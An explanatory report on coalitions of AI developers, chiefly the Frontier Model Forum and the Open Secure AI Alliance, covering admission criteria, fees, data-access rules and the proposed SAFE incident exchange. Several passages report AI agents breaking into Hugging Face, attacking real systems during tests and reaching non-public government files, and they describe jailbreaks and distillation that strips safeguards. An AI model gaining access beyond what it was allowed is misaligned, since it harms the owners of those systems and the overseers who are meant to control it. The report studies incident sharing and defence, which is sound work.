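# Membership and data-sharing rules in coalitions of AI developers, and what exclusion does

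## What coalitions of AI developers are and what their rules decide

Coalitions of AI developers are ongoing groups in which companies that build AI systems, many of them competitors, work together on safety. Members may share findings about weaknesses in their models, write common standards, pay for outside research or run tests. Some coalitions are legal entities with a staff and a board, and others are looser, but all have named members. Each needs rules on who may join and who may see what the members find, and these rules vary widely.

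The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has kept its membership small and limits its information-sharing agreement to members. The member firms signed the agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the most advanced ("frontier") models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The FMF had six members in June 2026, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta, according to its executive director (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

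The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI security tools led by the chipmaker Nvidia, began on 27 July 2026. Eight days later, NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reported that it had more than 120 member organisations. A larger coalition can include fewer of the companies whose models cause the most concern. All six FMF members develop leading models, whereas the alliance, which is twenty times larger, includes Visa, Uber and Capital One and still lacked OpenAI and Anthropic in early September, according to The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*.

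### Why competitors share safety findings, and why they hesitate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Developers train their models by similar methods on overlapping text and use similar safeguards, so a jailbreak that works on one company's model has a fair chance of working on another's, perhaps after small changes. The same is largely true of failures of agents, which are models that act on their own through software tools. An attacker who fails with one provider can also try another.

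Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It becomes adversarial when someone does it on a large scale against the provider's terms of service. Within a two-week period in February 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published a document on adversarial distillation. Meserole cited all three before a US House subcommittee and explained that it is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the student gains the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. Since the three companies face the same kind of attack, they would clearly benefit from sharing information about it.

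Failures can also harm a company that had no part in them. During a security test in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and code. Hugging Face belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance but not to the FMF, so it was not part of the channel OpenAI uses to exchange warnings with its closest competitors.

Developers also have concrete reasons to withhold safety findings, which often reveal how capable a model is. Anthropic's Mythos, for instance, was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of whether an agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities without help. Anthropic published that result itself in April 2026. A rival that had learned it months earlier through a safety channel would have known which capabilities Anthropic was ahead in and by how much.

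Liability also discourages sharing. A written account of a near miss may turn up later in a lawsuit or a regulator's file, and a company that has circulated one can no longer claim that it did not know. A developer that spends months on a flaw and its fix, then shares both, also lets its competitors benefit from its work. Some of the hesitation is about the law. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export control rules, and on when the public could obtain information that a firm had volunteered to a government agency.

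Publishing everything would not solve this, because a description that lets a defender fix a vulnerability also shows an attacker where it is. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has experts review all its material on AI and cyber threats before release, and its *AI-Cyber Workstream* gives "significant security risks and information hazards" as the reason.

### Two separate rules

An admission rule sets the criteria and procedure for becoming a member. Under open membership, anyone who meets the published conditions may join, and existing members cannot refuse them. Under exclusive membership, a newcomer needs the existing members' consent.

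A data-access rule determines who may contribute findings, see them, use them and pass them on. A rule can grant some of these permissions without the others. For example, a body might accept incident reports from anyone but show them only to a small staff, or let members read a finding but forbid them to repeat it to their customers.

A single data-access rule may not suit every kind of information that a coalition's members hold. In a policy brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. In its scheme, incident reporting is one-way, typically from a company to an authority, and takes place after the event and within a set time. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, with the affected parties in contact throughout. Information sharing does not require an incident. For example, one developer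 can warn others of a weakness that nobody has yet exploited. The Forum worries that a channel built without regard to these differences will be too broad to act on or too narrow to allow real oversight.

Admission and data access are separate choices, and existing bodies and proposals fill all four combinations.

| | Open data (anyone may see it) | Restricted data (members only, or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
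| Open membership | Open Secure AI Alliance: its members' open security tools | SAFE, the alliance's proposed channel for confidential incident reports |
| Exclusive membership | FMF: its public technical reports | FMF: its 2025 sharing agreement |

Both organisations appear twice because a coalition can have one admission rule and a separate data-access rule for each kind of material. The FMF publishes reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities but keeps its threat intelligence private. The alliance gives away tools, while the draft of SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange) provides for collecting information on incidents and near misses confidentially.

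The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites industry, researchers and government partners to join through an enrolment page. This suggests open membership, but it is unclear from the invitation whether anyone can reject an applicant. The Frontier Model Forum counts as exclusive because its criteria require a judgement about the applicant. Its slow growth is consistent with that label but doesn't prove it. The Forum announced its only two additions, Amazon and Meta, in May 2024.

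Open membership works poorly with members-only data, because anyone who wants the data can join to get it, and information shared among 120 organisations is hard to keep secret. A coalition that anyone can join therefore has to restrict access further, within its own membership. The SAFE proposal seems to do this through a central process that collects and analyses reports, informs the affected parties and publishes only the lessons.

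### Public goods, club goods and spillovers

These rules can produce what economists call a public good, a benefit that nobody can keep others from using and that one person's use does not reduce for others. On 4 August 2026 the French developer Mistral released Shieldstral, a safety classifier (a model that sorts content into safe and unsafe), with open weights under a permissive licence. Anyone can download and run it, including companies that have never contributed code to the alliance.

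A club good is a benefit that members can share without using it up but can keep from outsiders. If Google recognises a group of attackers by their methods and sends a description to the five other firms over the FMF's private channel, all six can use it, but a seventh developer facing the same attackers does not receive it.

Spillover is the part of a coalition's benefit or harm that reaches developers outside it. If a warning from another FMF member had led OpenAI to contain its agents in time, Hugging Face would have benefited from a coalition it does not belong to. A harmful spillover might come from the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language account of the plan, reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers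 of open models, who might have little part in writing its standards.

The data-access rule largely determines whether a finding becomes a club good, available only to members, or a public good. A coalition can publish a finding at any time but can't reverse the decision, which is a reasonable argument for sharing it only with members at first. However, this caution harms outsiders and the people who use their models. Publication also has a drawback, because companies that benefit without joining have less reason to join and do their share of the work.

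### Four ways of being outside

A developer may be missing from a membership list because the members rejected its application. Some refusals probably never become public, since neither the coalition nor the applicant has much to gain from announcing one.

A developer that does not meet the written criteria is ineligible, so the members do not need to vote. For example, a start-up that adapts other companies' models has no frontier model of its own, so it cannot qualify for a body of frontier developers, however good its safety work is. Ineligibility is harder to distinguish from refusal when the members write the criteria themselves. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. According to 李, the planners do not expect Meta or many open-model developers to be in the first round, although a developer could come in later if one of its models reached the threshold.

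Other developers meet the membership criteria but cannot afford membership. The fee may be the smaller part of the expense, since a member may also need lawyers to clear what it shares, engineers to answer queries and money for outside audits. Some organizations make joining more affordable by offering membership tiers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which develops common standards for AI agents, has Gold, Silver and Associate members. In such schemes, members in the cheaper tiers usually have less say in decisions.

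Self-exclusion means choosing to stay out of a coalition one could join. In November 2026, several governments and ten AI companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the declaration remained open to new endorsements and that Google and Meta had not signed. The absence of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI from the Open Secure AI Alliance at its launch looks similar, but Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, found the reasons unclear, and a company that received no invitation before launch day has not really chosen to stay out.

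A membership list doesn't show why a developer is absent. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, signed a White House accord on AI safety in 2026 alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is not among the FMF's six members. The FMF may have turned it down, or SpaceX may have fallen short of the criteria or never asked to join. The remedy depends on the reason. Lower fees would not help a company that the members refused, nor would a fairer vote help one that thinks membership isn't worthwhile. A developer can also belong to one coalition and not another. Meta, for example, is a member of the FMF but is not part of the Paris call.

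### The main bodies at the end of 2026

Four of the bodies below were operating in early December 2026. SAFA was still a plan.

| Body | Year | Convenor | Members | What they share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (FMF) | 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | 6 (June 2026) | Threats, vulnerabilities and capability findings among members; public reports | Operating |
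| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | 2024 | OASIS Open, a standards organisation | 10 premier sponsors, plus others | Security frameworks and guidance | Operating |
| Agentic AI Foundation | 2025 | Linux Foundation | 305 (October 2026) | Open standards for AI agents | Operating |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 2026 | Nvidia; Linux Foundation since September | More than 120 (August 2026) | Open security tools | Operating; SAFE only a draft |
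| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) | None yet | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Rules undecided | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |

Most of the membership figures come from the coalitions themselves. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced its 305 members less than a year after its launch, and they include the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada, so this total, too, mostly counts organisations other than frontier developers. The entry for CoSAI is less reliable because it comes from an unsigned reference page titled *CoSAI*. If the page's list of premier sponsors is right, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia all belong to that coalition, whose work Intel described as covering software supply chains, preparing defenders and security governance. Companies that stay out of each other's coalitions in one field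 may well cooperate in another. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the FMF and the Open Secure AI Alliance.

Most of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeated the story but warned that her outlet had not verified it and that the body's enforcement powers remained an open question. The project itself is real, since OpenAI had said publicly on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The name, timetable and division of tasks could still change.

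Two further arrangements have so far fallen short of being coalitions. The signatories of the Paris call said they would work towards a public repository of non-sensitive information from AI risk assessments, in a standard format that would let readers compare models. The text is non-binding, and an expert interviewed in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* expected little from it unless regulators followed up. The White House accord has six signatories and firmer dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* listed an external auditor for each company by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls a month later. Those milestones cover each company's handling of its own models, and none calls for the six to share their findings with each other.

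## Rules on who may join

A developer that wants to join a coalition needs to know what it must be able to do, how it must prove this, who will judge the proof, what it will pay, and how it could later lose its membership. The Frontier Model Forum explains the required abilities and proof in some detail but leaves most of the other questions open.

### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of applicants

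In 2023 the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum offered membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to the models' safety and are willing to support joint work. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* defines frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, this definition excludes a developer whose best model only matches the most advanced existing one, and it could exclude even a founder once a competitor released a better model.

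The present definition, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, is looser. A frontier model is now a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Suppose the best model from a year ago scores 60 on a set of benchmarks and a model released today scores 80. A developer whose model scores 65 meets the definition now. In a year, if no other model at least 12 months old scores higher than 80, the same developer will need a model that scores above 80.

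The Forum deliberately widened the definition to include more organisations that could contribute to its work. Models can be compared using ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities, but the definition doesn't specify which ones. A model may beat last year's leader at mathematics but lose to it at programming, so somebody still has to judge borderline cases.

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page required applicants to give evidence that they had the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models. The founders' 2023 text used "develop and deploy". Under the newer wording, a cloud company that serves other firms' frontier models to millions of customers could qualify without training one itself.

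To meet the safety criterion, an applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, through processes that may delay or suspend deployment. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

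Only the acknowledgement and the guidelines have to be public. An applicant could presumably show the Forum its review process in confidence, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how strict the Forum is. The wording about delay requires only a process that could hold back a model, so a company that has reviewed twenty models and released every one on schedule might still satisfy it.

The remaining criterion is contribution, which requires members to take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) still listed all three criteria, in shorter form, that December.

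Only Amazon and Meta are known to have joined under these rules. The Frontier Model Forum said when they joined that both companies had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and that they had a record of building safety measures into development. "Building toward" is a looser standard than proven ability, since it could cover a company that does not yet have a frontier model. No company much smaller than Amazon or Meta has joined under these rules, so it is unknown whether the Forum would apply the standard as loosely to one.

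### Who decides, and what a place costs

The FMF's operating board consists of representatives of its members, and the annual report lists one from each of the six firms. OpenAI's representative is its head of national security policy, and Microsoft's is its chief responsible AI officer. The board probably decides on applications, or at least approves the decisions. On its membership page, the Forum gives an email address for enquiries but does not state who decides, by what majority, or on what grounds it may refuse an applicant.

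The published criteria don't include a voting rule, so an applicant can't tell whether a single company could block it. A simple majority would require four of the board's six votes, while a unanimity rule would let any one company keep out its closest competitor. Competition law limits how far rivals may use such a power.

The Forum does not publish its fee either. It is funded by members' fees, and its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Six equal shares of the 2025 figure would be $500,000 each, or $1.5 million over the minimum of three years. This is only a rough estimate, since the Forum may charge members different amounts.

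The Open Secure AI Alliance's host organisation, the Linux Foundation, decides who may join. The foundation, a non-profit that runs many open-source software projects, took over the alliance's governance on 2 September 2026. It describes itself as neutral ground for companies that also compete, though it was one of the alliance's inaugural partners in July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

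Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, described the procedure at a conference in Prague in October. He told Tech.eu that the Foundation was vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds of companies", and that there were some companies and organisations "that you may not want to be part of this". He had been asked why OpenAI was not a member, but he did not say that OpenAI had applied. He named no criteria and was speaking for Nvidia, so his remarks are weak evidence of what the Foundation looks for.

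They are better evidence that somebody can turn an applicant away. This arrangement fits neither of the usual labels well. Existing members apparently do not vote on newcomers, as they would under exclusive membership, but meeting published conditions does not guarantee an applicant a place either. The vetting also seems to be recent. A month before the Foundation took charge, the alliance had already gathered its first 120 members, who probably did not go through such a slow process.

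The Foundation's other projects suggest what its rules may look like. In the Linux Foundation's *Participation Agreement* for one of them, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the Linux Foundation's right to refuse an applicant appears to concern unpaid debts to it. A similar clause would not keep out an unwelcome applicant with no such debts, so the alliance would need some other ground to exclude the kind of applicant Weatherford had in mind.

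Fees are easiest to find for the Agentic AI Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, whose *Members* page lists the price and rights for each membership tier.

| Tier | Fee if already in the Linux Foundation | Fee if not | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum (at most 8; closed to new members) | $350,000 | $370,000 | Guaranteed board seat, full voting rights |
| Gold | $200,000 | $220,000 | May nominate someone for election to a shared board seat |
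| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000 by headcount | $10,000 to $95,000 by headcount | May nominate people to committees |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and governments) | None | None | No vote or board seat |

Silver fees depend on the headcount of the ultimate parent company, so a start-up of 50 people pays the top Silver rate if a corporation with 5,000 employees owns it. Silver members must also belong to the Linux Foundation itself. Other Linux Foundation projects also require two memberships. For example, a fund connected with financial software is open only to organisations that belong to both the Linux Foundation and the Fintech Open Source Foundation.

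At most eight of the Agentic AI Foundation's 305 members can hold a guaranteed board seat. The foundation is far easier to join than the FMF, but most of its members get much less control. Each of the FMF's six members has a board seat, and a seventh would presumably expect one too. Each admission would therefore dilute the existing members' control, which gives them a reason for caution unrelated to safety.

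### Taking part without being a member

In some coalitions, membership is mainly a way to fund and steer the work, and non-members can contribute to it too. OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) opens technical projects to anyone, so engineers can write code for them even if their employers cannot afford the membership fee. A governing board oversees the money.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) works similarly, with premier sponsors and a governing board whose co-chairs come from Google and Cisco. It describes itself as an open ecosystem of AI and security experts and invites them into its workstreams. A company can therefore help write CoSAI's guidance without its models having to meet a capability requirement.

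The AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development, distinguishes more sharply between those who pay and those who do the work. It says that an organisation joins its governance by committing to be an "anchor sponsor" of a major part of the programme, while any individual who contributes to a project counts as a collaborator. Its associated membership body offers cheaper terms to small companies and "industry-aligned non-profits". The AI Alliance tells applicants that dues to that body fund policy work and advocacy, so a member helps to fund lobbying for positions it may not share. The FMF says that it does not lobby.

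Governments can also convene developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a consortium for its AI Safety Institute with more than 200 initial members. They included AI companies, academics, government researchers and civil society groups, according to Nvidia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*. Members brought expertise to working groups, and Nvidia also planned to use its computing resources and open-source safety tools in the work. A university department that studies measurement could join alongside a frontier developer because NIST wanted several kinds of knowledge, including model training.

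### Keeping a place

FMF members owe the Forum money and attendance. The membership criteria list what "member firms must" do, which suggests that members must also keep their safety record up to standard after joining. But neither the membership page nor the annual report gives grounds or a procedure for suspending or expelling a member.

Under the 12-month definition, a member whose best model falls behind last year's leader no longer has a frontier model. It might keep its place because it still has the "expertise and resources" to build one, or because it deploys other companies' models at scale. It would be harder to justify keeping a member that withdrew its published guidelines or ended its outside evaluations, because the Forum explicitly requires both. The Forum has never announced how it would handle either situation.

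Expulsion is also one of the few penalties a voluntary body has. When the FMF began, Futurism called it "mostly symbolic", arguing that no government could enforce its rules with fines, sanctions or prosecutions. A credible threat of expulsion would partly answer that criticism, because an expelled company would lose its board seat and the warnings that members send each other. The threat is less credible while nobody outside the FMF knows what would lead to expulsion.

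### Three hypothetical applicants

The coalitions' membership rules are easier to compare when applied to the same three hypothetical organisations. The first is a company of 60 people that releases small open-weight models. The second is a developer with thousands of staff and one of the world's strongest models, which has never published a safety framework. The third is a non-profit institute that tests other people's models for dangerous capabilities and trains none of its own.

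| Applicant | FMF | Open Secure AI Alliance | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight developer | The capability criterion stops it | Within the groups invited; must pass vetting | Silver, $10,000 for a newcomer |
| Large developer with no published framework | The requirement to publish guidelines stops it | Within the groups invited; must pass vetting | Silver at $95,000 or Gold at $220,000 |
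| Safety institute that trains no models | The capability criterion stops it | Within the groups invited; must pass vetting | Associate, free once approved, no vote |

If the small developer's models are two years behind the leaders', it fails the 12-month test, however careful it is. If it then found a cheaper training method and built a model that beat last year's best, it would have a frontier model, but it would still need to show that it could develop or deploy such models at scale, meet the safety criterion and pay the fee. If seven members split a $3 million annual budget equally, each would pay about $430,000 a year, perhaps the salaries of two or three engineers.

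Releasing open weights should not disqualify a developer from the Frontier Model Forum. The membership criterion requires a process that may lead to "delay or suspension". A developer cannot suspend a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, but it can delay an open-weight release as easily as any other. Meta, OpenAI and Google have all released open-weight models and are members.

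The large developer passes the capability test but does not qualify. Its private safety work might be excellent, but the rule requires public guidelines and a public acknowledgement of the risks. Writing the guidelines would take little effort, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has published briefs on what a safety framework should contain and how to set its thresholds. The acknowledgement may be harder for a company whose leaders have spent years calling such risks imaginary. A framework published the week before the application would also be weak evidence of a "track record", although the FMF does not say how long a record has to be.

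The requirement to publish guidelines is the FMF rule most likely to improve an applicant. A company excluded for lacking them can publish them, which benefits the public even if the company never joins. By contrast, companies whose models are too weak to qualify can only get in by building stronger ones, an odd incentive for a safety body to create. There is no public example of a developer adopting a safety framework in order to join, so the benefit of the guidelines requirement is plausible but unconfirmed.

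The institute could not qualify for membership whatever documents it submitted, because it neither develops nor deploys frontier models and the criteria make no exception for evaluators. It could still work with the Forum as an invited expert or receive money from the AI Safety Fund, but neither would give it a seat on the board. The fund is a $12 million research fund supported by the Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second.

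The institute has a better claim to membership of the Open Secure AI Alliance. The alliance's invitation already covers researchers, and the draft of SAFE would go further by including independent security researchers, standards organisations and evaluation providers among the intended members, alongside model developers, their business customers and operators of critical infrastructure. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The institute can still influence the text before joining, because the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* invites anyone with relevant experience to comment and propose changes.

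### Is selective entry justified?

Supporters of selective entry can argue that it builds trust. A company that reports an unfixed weakness in its own model gives competitors information they could use against it, so it will report more readily if it knows every recipient. In a group of six, each member can learn how the others behave, and a leak has only a few possible sources. A three-year commitment also helps, because a company that has paid for three years has more to lose from a breach than one that has just joined.

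The record is consistent with this argument but does not settle it. The FMF's six members signed an information-sharing agreement, while the far larger alliance has only a draft. But the FMF did not reach its agreement until March 2025, well over a year after its founding, and the alliance published its proposal about a week after it began, so it is too early to say that the larger body is slower. The FMF's agreement also came ten months after Amazon and Meta joined, so growing from four members to six did not prevent it, though nobody has tried such an agreement with twenty.

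A second argument for limiting membership to companies that train the most capable models is that some weaknesses appear only in those models, so a company that has never trained one may have little to report and may misread what it receives. This is reasonable for discussions of, say, how a model behaves during training. It is much less convincing for safety work in general, because the people who know most about a danger often don't train models. For example, the FMF's annual report cites the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, as one of the novel evaluations that its funding supported. The test was developed by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that is not a member of the Forum. Outside biosafety experts also took part in the working groups that informed several of the Forum's briefs.

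Protecting sensitive findings is a good reason to restrict who sees the details of a new attack, but a coalition doesn't have to exclude an institute to do this. It can admit the institute and share those details with only some members.

Critics are wrong to say that a capability criterion admits only incumbents. Meta was outside the Forum when it began, as Futurism noted at the time, but joined within a year. The definition of a frontier model has also become easier to meet. A weaker version of the objection is still valid, because both companies that joined were already among the largest technology firms in the world, and no others had joined by June 2026. A rule that requires a developer to stay within a year of the leaders and have the resources to work at scale will mostly favor wealthy companies, even if nobody intended that.

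The case for selectivity therefore supports some of the FMF's criteria better than others. Trust depends on how a company handles risks and secrets, which the safety record and the three-year commitment are meant to show. A company's model capability is weak evidence of how it handles either. Capability is easier to justify as a condition for joining particular exchanges about the newest models, where an outsider would have nothing to add.

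The Forum could admit evaluators and smaller developers as non-voting members, as the Agentic AI Foundation does with approved non-profits, and keep the safety criterion for everyone. The six would retain control of the budget and the board, which would make the change easier for them to accept. But the newcomers would have no vote on the admission rule, so a small developer that later reached the frontier would still need the approval of the companies it had caught up with.

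## Rules on who may share and see safety findings

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic finds a jailbreak that gets Claude to explain how to make a virus more contagious. With small changes, it also works on models from OpenAI, Google and a small developer that belongs to no coalition. Anthropic can fix Claude without telling anyone, but if it wants the other developers to fix their models, it needs a channel for sharing the jailbreak. The channel's data-access rule determines who receives the jailbreak, how much detail they see, what they may do with it and how long it stays secret.

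### Sending the jailbreak through the Frontier Model Forum

Under the FMF's agreement of March 2025, Anthropic may send the jailbreak to the five other members, but the small developer does not receive it. An independent researcher who found the same jailbreak would have to report it to one of the six companies and hope that company passed the warning on.

Members may share three categories of finding, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

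| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Groups of attackers, their methods, signs of an intrusion |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, acting autonomously |

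The agreement is meant only to manage serious risks to national security and public safety. The virus jailbreak clearly poses such a risk. A jailbreak that only gets a chatbot to write insults presumably doesn't, although the same trick may work on a more dangerous request.

Before sending the jailbreak, Anthropic would probably remove any customer's name and anything that shows how it trains its models. It would have to keep the actual text, because an engineer at Google needs it to test whether the jailbreak works on Gemini. The Forum has not published its rules on this, and has said only in general terms that its systems protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

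The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which the recipients may use the material: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI could, for example, generate hundreds of variations on the jailbreak and train its model to refuse them, but it could not use the material to make its model better at virology.

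These limits on use are harder to apply to capabilities of concern. If Google learns that a competitor's unreleased model can break into corporate networks unaided, it may use that knowledge to prepare its defences. But its managers will still have that knowledge when they decide how soon to release their own next model, even if the rules forbid using it for that purpose.

The Forum has not announced a deadline for making shared findings public. Before the agreement, it helped notify researchers at other member firms when Anthropic published several jailbreak techniques and when OpenAI published reports on attackers. If Anthropic did the same with the virus jailbreak and gave the other members advance notice, they could fix their models before publication. The small developer would find out on publication day, at the same time as any attackers who read the paper.

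### What the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which had helped them make their models more secure. According to the update, members had also used these exchanges to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which are requests in fields such as biology that may serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, and to build datasets for testing how models respond to them.

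The Forum gave no figures, so it is unclear how many jailbreaks the six companies exchanged or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. The claim that the exchange improved security also comes from the Forum, which runs it. The Forum could provide far better evidence by publishing the typical time between a warning and a fix, which wouldn't help attackers much.

In the same update, the Forum said it intended to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. There is no public sign that this pilot has begun. In May 2026 the Forum was still "working to expand" the arrangement to other frontier companies. It named no outside participant on its information-sharing page in late June, and the February update was still the newest item in its news list in September. A trial may have started without an announcement, since a new participant might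 prefer to stay anonymous.

Some members seem to be cooperating more closely with each other than with the rest. In April, Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Forum. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the same three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Lehane's remark doesn't show whether they were using the Forum's agreement or a separate arrangement.

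The agreement is not public, so outsiders can't judge terms that would normally determine whether such an arrangement works. The Forum calls the sharing voluntary, which may mean that a member can read everything the others send and never contribute. Outsiders also don't know whether a sender can leave out a particular rival, whether a recipient may pass a warning to a contractor or a government, what penalty there is for using a finding commercially, or whether a company that leaves must delete what it has received.

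### What SAFE would require

The Open Secure AI Alliance's draft for SAFE, its proposed exchange for incident reports, might not cover the virus jailbreak, because it mainly deals with what AI agents do. Members would have to report an incident if an AI system gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it lacked permission, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). A jailbreak that only produces dangerous text wouldn't meet any of these criteria. But if an agent read a jailbreak on a web page and then copied files from a hospital's server, the company running the agent would have to report the incident.

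Members would also report certain near misses. These may be the most useful reports, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). When an agent misuses access it should never have had, there may be no software flaw to patch and no recognisable code for other companies to look for. They can learn from the pattern of behaviour instead, and an agent that tries and fails to cross a boundary shows that pattern without the damage. Near misses are also the easiest incidents to keep quiet about, because there is no victim to complain.

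The draft states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," and an operator that believed the target was simulated would still have to report the event. This would cover the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which their models attacked real systems during tests. SiliconANGLE reported that a configuration error had left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet.

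The table combines what Axios and the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported about the draft's deadlines. It also shows when each deadline would fall for a company that learns of an incident on a Monday, assuming they all run from that day.

| Step | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisations | As soon as possible | 2 November 2026, if it can |
| Tell customers whose data was credibly exposed | 72 hours | 5 November |
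| Send SAFE a confidential first report | 4 business days | 6 November |
| Publish preliminary findings, where appropriate | 30 days | 2 December |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 31 January 2027 |

The Frontier Model Forum's brief warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the root cause already. SAFE's staged reporting partly avoids this problem because the first report can be incomplete. However, security, legal and investigative constraints can all override the 30-day deadline.

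Deadlines also have no effect until somebody notices the incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data, and told the government on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. SAFE's rules could have cut the delay after August to a few days, but they would not have revealed the breach in June. They might have made the search faster, because members would have to preserve the prompts, the agent's steps, its tool use, and the permissions and credentials it held.

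Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". Most members would probably see the lessons from an incident but not the raw report. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could publish reusable tests, rules for detecting similar behaviour and recommended settings. The foundation also wants independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings.

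SAFE is modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which US pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes in confidence. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from an AI company, argues that the aviation system works because NASA holds the reports instead of the regulator, the law waives penalties for qualifying reports, and NASA removes identities before anything enters the database. SAFE has no comparable body to hold the raw reports, no waiver of penalties, and no guarantee of full anonymity. Under the draft, regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights, so a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records that a company had preserved for SAFE.

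Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But he was promoting the proposal, and agreeing with a draft is much easier for a company than handing over evidence against itself. TinyFish's objection seems stronger, at least for serious incidents, though a company may be willing to report near misses without legal protection.

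On 2 September the Open Secure AI Alliance still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so SAFE's rules were not yet in force. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, but neither company had joined the alliance, so the rules might never apply to them.

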